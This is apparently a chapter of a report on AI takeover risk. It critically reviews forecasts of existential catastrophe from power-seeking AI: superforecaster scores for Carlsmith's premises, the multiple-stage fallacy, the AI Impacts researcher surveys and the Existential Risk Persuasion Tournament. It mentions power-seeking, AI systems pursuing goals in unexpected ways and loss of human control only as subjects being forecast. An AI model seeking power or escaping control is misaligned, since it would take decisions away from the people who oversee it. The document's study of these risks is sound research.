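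Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for superforecasters to review the report. In September 2022, 21 of them scored the premises, each working alone. Good Judgment labelled ten of them AI experts. It then moved the questions to a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in and the forecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers. After a last round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

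| Percent | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecaster median, September 2022 | Superforecaster median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65 | 67.5 | 80 |
| Incentives | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| High-impact failures | 65 | 30 | 25 |
| Disempowerment | 40 | 13.5 | 5 |
| Catastrophe | 95 | 76.5 | 40 |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Stated total | 5 | 0.3 | 1 |

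By May 2023 the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, with medians that multiply to 42 percent, compared with his 21 percent. They were much less pessimistic about the last three, where the product is 0.5 percent, compared with his 25 percent. They thought it quite likely that people would have strong reasons to build systems that are hard to make safe, but they expected people to prevent or contain the worst failures. The disagreement is mostly about how well humanity would respond, so evidence about the pace of AI progress would do little to settle it.

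They gave 40 percent to the last premise, that it would be a catastrophe for humans to lose power permanently. Whether that is true is largely an ethical question, as Carlsmith points out, and a good forecasting record doesn't qualify anyone to answer it. Without that premise, the product of the medians is 0.5 percent for takeover itself, about a tenth of Carlsmith's figure.

Good Judgment also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median forecasts were a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6 percent chance that loss of control over it leads to existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4 percent. The same group had put the chance of Carlsmith's "advanced, planning, strategically aware" systems by 2070 at 80 percent, twice its figure for AGI. The definitions differ, so the answers don't contradict each other, but Carlsmith wondered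 whether the difference justified such a large gap.

The results changed Carlsmith's views only somewhat. He had not found the written arguments persuasive, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-range questions, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers than his. (Some experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were also unpersuaded by superforecasters.) But he accepted that the superforecasters' low numbers should make him less confident, since high ones would have made him more confident.

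### Medians don't multiply

The bottom two rows of the superforecasters' table, the product of the medians and the median stated total, are hard to reconcile. Between September 2022 and May 2023, the product fell by about three quarters while the stated total more than tripled, so the product went from three times the stated total to a fifth of it. A modeller could conclude that the superforecasters had become less worried or more worried, depending on which row they used.

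Multiplying the median scores for each premise can give a different result from taking the median of the experts' individual products. Suppose three experts score two premises. The first gives 10 and 90 percent, the second gives 50 and 50, and the third gives 90 and 10. Their individual products are 9, 25 and 9 percent, so the median product is 9 percent. But the median for each premise is 50 percent, and the product of those medians is 25 percent. The results differ because the two experts who think the outcome is unlikely doubt different premises, so neither premise's median reflects how strong their doubts are.

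Multiplying the medians can also understate the median product. If three experts score two premises at 90 and 40 percent, 40 and 90 percent, and 30 and 30 percent, the product of the medians is 16 percent, while the median of the three experts' products is 36 percent.

In the September 2022 round, 20 of the 21 superforecasters gave a usable number for every premise. Multiplying each person's six answers and then taking the median of those products gives 0.14 percent, while multiplying the median answers for each premise gives 0.9 percent. As in the first example, different forecasters doubted different premises. One gave the timelines premise 5 percent, another gave alignment difficulty 5 percent, and a third gave high-impact failures one in 100,000. The mean of the 20 products is about 1.5 percent, and more than half of that comes from one forecaster whose answers multiply to 16 percent.

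Some forecasters also gave total probabilities that didn't match their answers on the six premises. One put the total at 15 percent, though their six answers multiply to 0.4 percent. Another put it at 5 percent, with answers that multiply to 0.007 percent. They may have misread the question about the total, or trusted their overall impression more than the chain of steps.

It is safer to multiply each person's answers together before combining across people, and to keep the stated totals as a separate set of forecasts. The order wouldn't matter with geometric means, because the product of the geometric means equals the geometric mean of the products. But one superforecaster put disempowerment at 0.0 percent, which would make the combined probability zero.

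### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objects to the common practice of listing the stages an event must pass through and multiplying their probabilities. He argues in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* that a person can make almost anything look improbable this way, including things that go on to happen. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses the example of a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a chance of about 50 percent, and arrived at 2 percent. Once Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning gave 25 percent, while prediction markets gave 74 percent.

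Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but people find it hard to estimate them that way. Passing four stages was strong evidence that Trump was a better candidate than Silver had thought, so Silver should have given the fifth and sixth much more than 50 percent.

Carlsmith's premises are linked in a similar way. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless with AI, and the premises about alignment difficulty and disempowerment each have a 10 percent chance of being true in a careful world and a 70 percent chance in a careless one. Each then averages 40 percent, which matches Carlsmith's figures. Multiplying 40 percent by 40 percent gives 16 percent, but the chance that both are true is 25 percent (the average of 1 and 49), because learning that one is true makes a careless world, and therefore the other premise,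 more likely. With Carlsmith's other four numbers unchanged, the total rises from 5.1 to 8.0 percent. Carlsmith did mean the 40 percent for disempowerment to assume that the earlier premises are true, so the example shows only the error that comes from estimating it without that assumption.

Reluctance to give high probabilities has a similar effect. If a forecaster never goes above 90 percent on any premise, their overall probability can't exceed about 53 percent with six premises or 28 percent with twelve, however strong the case is.

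A chain of premises also leaves out other paths to the same result. People might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in the second premise. Growiec and Prettner's shorter formula for doom partly avoids this problem by adding up two paths.

Two of the reviewers, Kokotajlo and Soares, raised the fallacy against Carlsmith. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44 percent, but Kokotajlo's stated total was 65 percent. Soares used three steps instead of six, with probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. Soares also thought the argument was the wrong way round, because it is survival that requires many things to go right. If survival required six things, each with an 80 percent chance of going right, the chance of catastrophe would be 74 percent. Lifland made a related objection to framing the question as avoiding catastrophe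 instead of reaching lasting safety.

Carlsmith anticipated much of this criticism. He lists the same biases in the report and concedes that the total is a lower bound, to which he would add a percentage point or two for paths to catastrophe that the premises leave out. In an appendix, he rewrites the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent. He also restates the original premises as claims that things will go well, which gives about a 95 percent chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. He admits that the rewriting does little to remove the biases, partly because he was already used to the six premises and made the new numbers consistent with the old ones. The positive version doesn't answer Soares either, because it only negates the same six premises and adds nothing else that has to go right.

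Carlsmith's better reply is that asking for a single number has biases too. A short description of a takeover can hide how many separate things have to happen. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he wrote that he didn't see giving up decomposition as a solution. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses the opposite mistake, in which people overestimate the chance of a chain of independent events because they don't multiply the probabilities. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that a list of alternative paths can also mislead. If ten independent routes to takeover each have a 10 percent chance, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one happens.

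Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether multiplying gave them a different answer from estimating the total directly. It seems to have done so for some of them. The median stated total was about twice the median individual product in September 2022. By May 2023 it was five times the product of the medians, although that gap may also reflect the fact that a product of medians can differ from the median of the products. Errors of that size matter to a modeller who wants to anchor on one person's product, but they explain very little of the disagreement between Thorstad and Kokotajlo, whose own answers, when multiplied, still differ by a factor of about two million.

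## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

The probabilities for Carlsmith's premises came from a few dozen people who had a long report to read first. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, instead asks large numbers of AI researchers for quick estimates. It ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and the paper on the first was among the most discussed scientific papers of 2017. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports the forerunner of these surveys, a 2012–13 poll in which the median respondent gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of existing by 2040.

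### Who answered, and what each person saw

AI Impacts selects survey participants by where they have published. In 2016 it wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) went to about 4,271 authors from the same conferences, a random half of those whose addresses the organisers could find, and 738 (17 percent) replied.

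The 2023 survey was much larger. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading conferences and journals. They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent. In a pilot, they offered some researchers $50 and others nothing. Those offered money replied much more often, so they offered everyone $50 in the main survey. They kept the invitations vague about the subject so that people with strong views about AI risk would have less reason to take part than if the subject line had mentioned extinction.

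Respondents were randomly assigned different questions and different versions of the same question, so none saw the whole survey. Random groups of several hundred people should hold nearly the same opinions on average, so if two versions get very different answers, the wording is probably responsible. Few surveys of AI risk allow this check, which showed that some differences in wording had large effects.

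### Tasks and occupations

The best-known result is the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast of the 1,714 people who answered this question in 2023 was a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The date for a 50 percent chance had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months between the last two surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were launched. The wider pool of respondents in 2023 doesn't seem to explain the jump, because the NeurIPS and ICML authors in that sample answered much like everyone else.

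Another 774 people answered a question about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 10 percent chance by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116, 69 years after the equivalent 50 percent date for HLMI.

The two dates ought to be close together. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one complicated task, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to think of an occupation they couldn't do. Both questions came with instructions to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service. Yet the gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

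Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they list several candidates. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's work may make full automation seem further off than reading the phrase "every task" does. Some people may have pictured robots when they read about occupations and software when they read about tasks, or ignored the instruction about adoption.

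This matters for takeover models because many of them start the dangerous period when AI overtakes people in general. A modeller who takes that date from the survey can choose 2047 (the date for HLMI) or 2116 (the date for occupations), and nothing in the survey shows which is better. In practice people usually choose 2047. Adamczewski checked twenty articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

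### Years or probabilities

Forecasts also differed greatly depending on whether respondents were asked for probabilities or for years. Those asked for probabilities gave them for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. (For HLMI the last date was 40 years ahead, because of a mistake in 2016 that AI Impacts has kept so that the surveys stay comparable.) Their answers consistently implied later dates. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2057, 34 years away, compared with 2040, 17 years away, for respondents who named years.

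The effect also shows in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. The table gives the median answers that Adamczewski reports for 2023.

| Event | Format | Median answers |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Respondents name years | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years, 90% in 50 years |
| HLMI | Respondents give probabilities | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |
| Full automation of labour | Respondents name years | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70 years, 90% in 100 years |
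| Full automation of labour | Respondents give probabilities | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20 years, 10% in 50 years |

When respondents were asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50 percent chance of arriving, the median answer was 20 years away, but when others were asked for the probability of HLMI by that year, the median answer was 30 percent. Depending on the event and the question format, the median chance of human-level AI within 20 years is 50 percent, 30 percent, 2 percent or something under 10 percent.

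Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. Takeover questions nearly always use fixed dates. If the same framing effect applies to them, takeover forecasts will be lower than another format would have produced, but nobody can check this with people whose answer is "never".

In 2023, 196 respondents gave probabilities that fell as the date moved further away. A cumulative probability cannot fall, because an event that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043. The organisers removed those answers.

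### From three answers to one curve

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data to test how much the combined forecast depends on the curve fitted to each person's three answers and on the method used to combine the curves.

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers by choosing the curve's two parameters to minimize the total squared error. For example, if a person gave 10, 50 and 90 percent for three dates and a curve gives 12, 49 and 95, the errors are 2, 1 and 5 points, and their squares add up to 30.

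Squared error counts a miss of ten points the same anywhere on the scale, even though moving from 90 to nearly 100 percent is a much bigger change of opinion than moving from 50 to 60, because it makes a likely event almost certain. When the gamma curve couldn't match all three answers, the procedure often matched two and gave little weight to the 10 or 90 percent answer. Adamczewski judged the fits extremely poor for more than 15 percent of the responses. Log loss penalises false certainty much more heavily and avoids the worst of these fits. Adamczewski instead used flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points.

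These repairs hardly changed the combined forecast. Taking the median of the individual curves instead of the mean did change it, and so did merging the questions about tasks and occupations. The table compares the original analysis with Adamczewski's preferred one, which uses the flexible curves, takes the median and gives the two questions equal weight.

| Analysis | 20 percent by | 50 percent by | 80 percent by |
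|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(For full automation, Adamczewski's table has 2110 where Grace and colleagues published 2116.)

The mean probability rises earlier than the median and then flattens out. For early dates, most respondents give low probabilities, but a minority give high ones, which pull the mean up. For late dates, most are nearly certain, but a minority of doubters pull the mean down. Because of those doubters, the mean for full automation doesn't reach 80 percent until 2843. By 2080, the answers on full automation form one cluster near zero and another near 100 percent, so neither the mean nor the median is close to many respondents' answers.

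The early part of the curve matters most for a takeover model. The original HLMI forecast reaches 20 percent in 2031, while Adamczewski's combined forecast reaches it in 2048. A modeller who anchored on the original forecast for 2030 would estimate a much more dangerous decade than one who used the combined forecast, though both come from the same survey.

Adamczewski is moderately confident that merging the two questions is an improvement, and much more confident that reports should show the range of opinion. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities of full automation ranging from 1 to 60 percent by 2048 and from 25 to 100 percent by 2103. Earlier graphs of the results included a narrow band around the curve to show how precisely the survey had measured the mean, but a casual reader could easily mistake its narrowness for agreement among the experts.

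### The extinction and disempowerment questions

In 2023, AI Impacts asked about the worst outcomes in four ways. Nearly everyone divided 100 percent among five long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", on the assumption that HLMI will exist at some point. Each person then saw one of three more direct questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

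| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Respondents | Median (percent) | Mean (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5 | 16.2 |
| "Future AI advances" | "Within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5 | 14.4 |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10 | 19.4 |
| HLMI, with an "extremely bad" long-run effect | None | 2,704 | 5 | 9.0 |

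The version limited to 100 years had the same median as the version without a date. Its mean was 1.8 percentage points lower, which could be chance. Taken literally, these answers imply that researchers expect almost all the danger to come before 2123. That would be reasonable if they think humanity will either lose control of AI in the next century or learn to manage it for good. It is just as possible that respondents had a general figure for AI catastrophe in mind and paid little attention to the date. Because no respondent saw both versions, the survey can't separate these explanations.

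The narrower question about inability to control AI had a median twice as high. This can't be right, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment.

The same thing happened in 2022, when the medians were also 5 and 10 percent. AI Impacts suggested then that the difference might be noise, since only 149 and 162 people had answered. Noise is a poor explanation for the 2023 result, because the groups were larger and a gap as large as the 3.2 points between the two means would occur less than 1 percent of the time if the wording made no difference. AI Impacts also suggested the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely a story is by how well it fits a familiar picture, so that adding a detail can make it seem more likely. AI escaping human control is the familiar picture of an AI catastrophe, and the broader question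 doesn't mention it. Some respondents may also have read the narrower question as assuming that people will fail to control AI, and estimated only how bad the result would be.

This is awkward for anyone modelling takeover, because the control question comes closest to it. The broader questions include deaths from the misuse of AI. All the questions combine extinction with disempowerment, so none gives a probability for takeover alone.

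Answers also changed more than the four medians show. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" effect fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of people who gave it at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent, but the median stayed at 5 percent. Most people answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can stay at 5 percent while opinion shifts on either side of it, and then change suddenly.

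### Looking for a dated anchor point

Only one of these questions has a date, October 2123, and it gives a 5 percent probability of extinction or disempowerment by then. Models usually need figures for 2030, 2050 and 2100. If the hazard rate is constant, 5 percent over a century is about 0.05 percent a year, which implies 0.4 percent by the end of 2030, 1.4 percent by 2050 and 3.9 percent by 2100. But if the danger is concentrated in the decades when AI overtakes people, the figures for 2050 and 2100 could both be close to 5 percent.

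A modeller could try to date the risk using the timing questions. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad effect if HLMI exists, and the combined forecast gives a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047. Multiplying the two gives 2.5 percent by 2047. The same calculation with full automation gives 2.5 percent by 2116, so the unexplained 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations carries over to the risk estimate.

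The multiplication also assumes that the catastrophe comes as soon as HLMI does, but respondents gave a median 10 percent chance that machines vastly better than humans at every profession would exist within two years of HLMI, and 60 percent within thirty years. If takeover needs such machines, the risk could arrive decades after HLMI. A model would need to include a separate delay, and the survey has no question about its length.

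Other questions are more useful for estimating the steps of a model than its overall probability. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Eighty-two percent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Respondents thought taking actions to gain power was the least likely trait, and it was the only one with a median answer below "even chance". That result is relevant to Carlsmith's fourth premise, though an AI system could seek power without causing the trillion dollars of damage that the premise requires.

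The survey provides even less information for models of power grabs. When AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 73 percent of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Respondents may have been concerned because they thought this scenario was likely or because they thought it would be terrible, so their level of concern can't be converted into a probability.

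### The fourth survey

The most recent results are in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026), whose subtitle sums up the respondents' view of AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The respondents had again published at leading AI venues, and they answered in December 2024. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a set of charts of AI scenarios and risk estimates, puts the median researcher's probability of catastrophe at 10 percent, double the 2023 figure. Globaia adds that nobody can convert this into a yearly risk because the question didn't specify a date.

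The doubling of the median may reflect only a small change of opinion. In 2023, at least 41 percent of those who answered each of the three direct questions had already given 10 percent or more, so the median would rise from 5 to 10 if another 9 percent of respondents moved up to that level. A difference in question wording could also produce a doubling. The control question had a median of 10 percent in both 2022 and 2023, so comparing its 2024 result with the 2023 result of one of the broader questions would show a doubling even if nobody had changed their mind.

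Another problem is that the answers were already more than a year old when the results came out. A modeller who treats the 2024 answers as current opinion assumes that opinion has changed little in the two years since, though forecasts of HLMI moved by thirteen years in the fourteen months before October 2023.

### The people who did not reply

The 5 percent figure from the 2023 survey made headlines and drew some hostile responses, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. One common objection is non-response bias, a kind of selection effect. 85 percent of the invited researchers didn't reply, and if people who worry about AI are more willing to answer the survey, the results overstate how worried researchers are.

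Self-selection can produce large differences. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard University answered a slightly adapted version of the undated extinction question. Their median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among the AI researchers. Some of that difference must come from other causes, such as the two years between the surveys, the altered wording and the use of ranges instead of free answers. An audience for a talk on AI risk is also far more strongly selected for interest in the subject than a list of everyone who published at six venues.

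A modest response bias could have lifted the median to 5 percent from a little below it, but a large bias would have been needed if most researchers thought the danger negligible. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad effect. If only half of all invited researchers held that view, reply rates of about 17 percent among them and 13 percent among the rest would have been enough to produce the 58 percent. If only 30 percent held it, they would have had to be about three times as likely to reply as the rest.

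In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, published in October 2025, Grace answers the objection that unconcerned people dropped out when they reached the questions about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end, and people answered on average 96 percent of the ordinary questions they saw. Even if the people who left or skipped the extinction questions were exactly the least worried ones, the median would still be 5 percent. Some questions have fewer responses because they were randomly assigned to only some of the participants, which critics had mistaken for people refusing to answer.

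The remaining possible source of bias is the people who never started the survey. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 15 percent of those who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Some people know of AI Impacts' connection with AI safety, but invitations with different logos and affiliations had similar response rates. Only 10 percent of respondents said that they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so AI safety specialists probably made up no more than about a tenth of respondents.

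The organisers also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but only about a tenth of the researchers were women. People who studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise the survey's overall probabilities of these outcomes.

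Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought about the subject "very little" or "a little", which at most meant that it had come up in conversation a few times. Their median was also 5 percent. Worry about extinction is very unlikely to have drawn them to the survey, so it is hard to believe that committed worriers produced the headline figure. Respondents could still differ from non-respondents in subtler ways, since people who enjoy speculating about the future might be more willing both to reply and to give odd possibilities a few percent. In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, machine learning researchers gave a median of 2 percent on a similar question.

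The argument supports the median better than the mean. Grace and colleagues note that people who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher numbers. If these people were also more willing to reply, they could have raised the mean of 16 percent without changing the median, and calculations of expected harm normally use the mean.

Answers from people who have hardly considered the question show that concern about extinction isn't confined to a small group of enthusiasts, but they are weak evidence about how large the danger is. Someone who can't remember ever thinking about the matter and writes "5 percent" may mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Such answers are also sensitive to format, and members of the public have given far lower figures after seeing example odds for other rare events. Grace accepts that the forecasts are rough and says they should prompt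 more careful analysis, with less weight on the exact numbers.

Selection bias could also arise earlier, when people choose a field. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. A perfect response rate wouldn't help, because people who think AI is a dead end, or too dangerous to work on, rarely publish at NeurIPS.

### The University College London survey

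*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers. It took a different approach, using open questions that people answer in their own words. The team, based at University College London, suspected that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and draw attention to extreme promises and threats, and wanted to know whether researchers shared those priorities.

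An open question avoids some of the problems with AI Impacts' wording. Respondents don't see the word "extinction" before answering, and they don't have to invent a percentage. But the question measures which concerns come to mind first, which depends on much more than probability. A researcher could believe that AI has a 5 percent chance of ending human civilisation and still write about misinformation, because it is happening now and the researcher knows something about it. The same person could appear worried about extinction in one survey and about misinformation in the other, without any change of opinion.

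The London survey's larger sample isn't necessarily more representative. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for its own 2023 survey. It also says the London team excluded about a fifth of completed questionnaires and doesn't appear to report any attempt to measure non-response bias. AI Impacts is defending its own survey here, but the difference in response rates is large. When 96 percent of invited researchers don't respond, even a slight link between people's opinions and their willingness to reply could distort the results, and a larger sample wouldn't correct that.

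## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its follow-up debate

The researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys gave quick estimates, and few had thought a great deal about AI risk. By contrast, from June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people make and debate forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were superforecasters. The rest were experts, including AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology and people who study threats to humanity in general.

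The Institute called this the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), a blog post about the results, the plan was for the experts to contribute their knowledge and the superforecasters their skill at prediction, so that the two groups would agree on accurate probabilities. After four months they still disagreed, most of all about AI.

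### Rewards for predicting other people

Participants first made forecasts alone. The Institute then put them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, later merged these into mixed teams, and finally let each team read another team's forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout. They also wrote down their reasoning, and the Institute gave prizes for good explanations.

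An organiser can easily pay forecasters for accuracy when a question resolves in two years, but can't wait until 2100 to pay for accurate forecasts about extinction. For dates after 2030, the Institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for accurately predicting other forecasters' answers. Each participant gave a probability and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say.

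The idea is that if the other forecasters are trying hard to find the right answer, the best way to predict their forecasts is to look for it too. The organisers can also calculate the scores within months, which removes the incentive to understate extinction risk that Growiec and Prettner see on Metaculus. But forecasters get no credit for knowing something the others don't, and they score well if they correctly predict a popular mistake.

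### The forecasts

The Institute asked about catastrophe, defined as AI causing the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as AI reducing the human population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts that Hadshar reports. "Top scorers" are the 20 percent of each group with the best reciprocal scores, and "AI experts" are the tournament's domain experts on AI.

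| Outcome | Group | Respondents | By 2030 (%) | By 2050 (%) | By 2100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 2.13 |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35 | 5 | 12 |
| Catastrophe | Top scorers, superforecasters | 16 | 0.001 | 0.46 | 1.82 |
| Catastrophe | Top scorers, AI experts | 5 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
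| Extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Extinction | Top scorers, superforecasters | 16 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.088 |
| Extinction | Top scorers, AI experts | 5 | 0.0003 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

The best-known figures are for extinction by 2100, which superforecasters put at 0.38 percent and AI experts at 3 percent, an eightfold difference. But the experts' median is 37 times the superforecasters' for 2050 and 200 times for 2030, so the choice of group matters most to a model of the next few years.

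The groups also disagree about the timing of the risk. Superforecasters place only 8 percent of the century's extinction risk before 2050, compared with 37 percent for the experts. The superforecasters' medians correspond to an average hazard rate that rises from about 0.0015 percent a year between 2030 and 2050 to 0.007 percent a year in the second half of the century, while the experts' rate falls from 0.054 to 0.039 percent. Multiplying the superforecasters' curve by eight would therefore match the experts' estimate for 2100 but fall far below their estimate for 2050.

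Small changes in who answers can move these medians substantially. Ten of the 88 superforecasters and eight of the 29 AI experts are missing from the results of a survey the Institute ran after the tournament. Without them, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 falls from 0.38 to 0.225 percent, and the experts' from 3 to 2 percent. The median for the top-scoring experts is less than a tenth of the median for all 29.

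Hadshar notes that in both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. If these scores also indicated accuracy about the distant future, a modeller should prefer the low figures. Some evidence suggests that people with good reciprocal scores are more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether that holds for questions about 2100. The superforecasters had an advantage because they were better at predicting one another; the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts, so they may just have known their colleagues.

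Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. People often assume that others think roughly as they do. Where most participants gave low numbers, that habit would lower a worried forecaster's score more than an unworried one's, regardless of who was right about AI.

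The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for every kind of extinction the Institute asked about, and participants who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about pandemics and nuclear war. So part of the gap may come from a general tendency to give high or low probabilities for disasters, rather than from knowledge of AI.

### If AI arrives sooner

The survey after the tournament asked for some forecasts on the assumption that AGI had arisen by 2070. The Institute defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world just as deeply.

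| Median probability of extinction (percent) | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, no assumption about AGI | 0.225 | 2 |
| By 2100, if AGI arises by 2070 | 1 | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arises by 2070 | 3 | 7 |

The experts' median is nine times the superforecasters', and still six times when both groups assume that AGI is built. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what happens once such systems exist. Extending the deadline to 2200 also triples the superforecasters' figure but barely changes the experts'. Superforecasters seem to expect the danger to build up slowly after AGI arrives, so a model that assumes the same short delay between AGI and catastrophe for both groups would misrepresent the superforecasters' view.

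These conditional answers are rougher than the tournament forecasts because people answered individually, with no reward for accuracy, and the question wasn't limited to extinction caused by AI.

Definitions again had a large effect on forecasts of when AGI would arrive. In the tournament, the Institute asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who also took the later survey gave this a 21 percent chance by 2050. In the later survey, which used the Institute's own definition of AGI, the median superforecaster gave it only a 13 percent chance by 2070. The AI experts' estimate fell from 46 percent by 2050 to 20 percent by 2070, though only five of them had answered the question about Bostrom. A modeller who multiplies a probability of AGI by a probability of extinction given AGI has to check that both are based on the same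 definition.

### Why the debate moved so few people

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they were offered money for persuading others.

Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. The debate took place in written comment threads, and one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and having forgotten the details by then. That participant had about a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous, and many of their notes looked hasty. Another had wanted to set up calls to find the source of disagreements. Experts also dropped out at a much higher rate than superforecasters (51 percent versus 19 percent), so their side was increasingly missing from the debate.

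The experts were unusual in that about 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists consider AI risk a top priority, so the gap between the two groups' forecasts may partly be a gap between people inside and outside that movement.

Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation, which is that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and done so more freely on distant questions, where they would not be embarrassed by the outcome. This would make the result less puzzling, since four months of argument should have brought participants closer if they had weighed evidence the way probability theory requires. In support, Karger and colleagues point out that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range.

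That pattern could also arise without bias, since someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The finding that these people overestimated how worried everyone else was is better evidence of bias, because the organisers could check those predictions.

### Two percent, or one in 30 million

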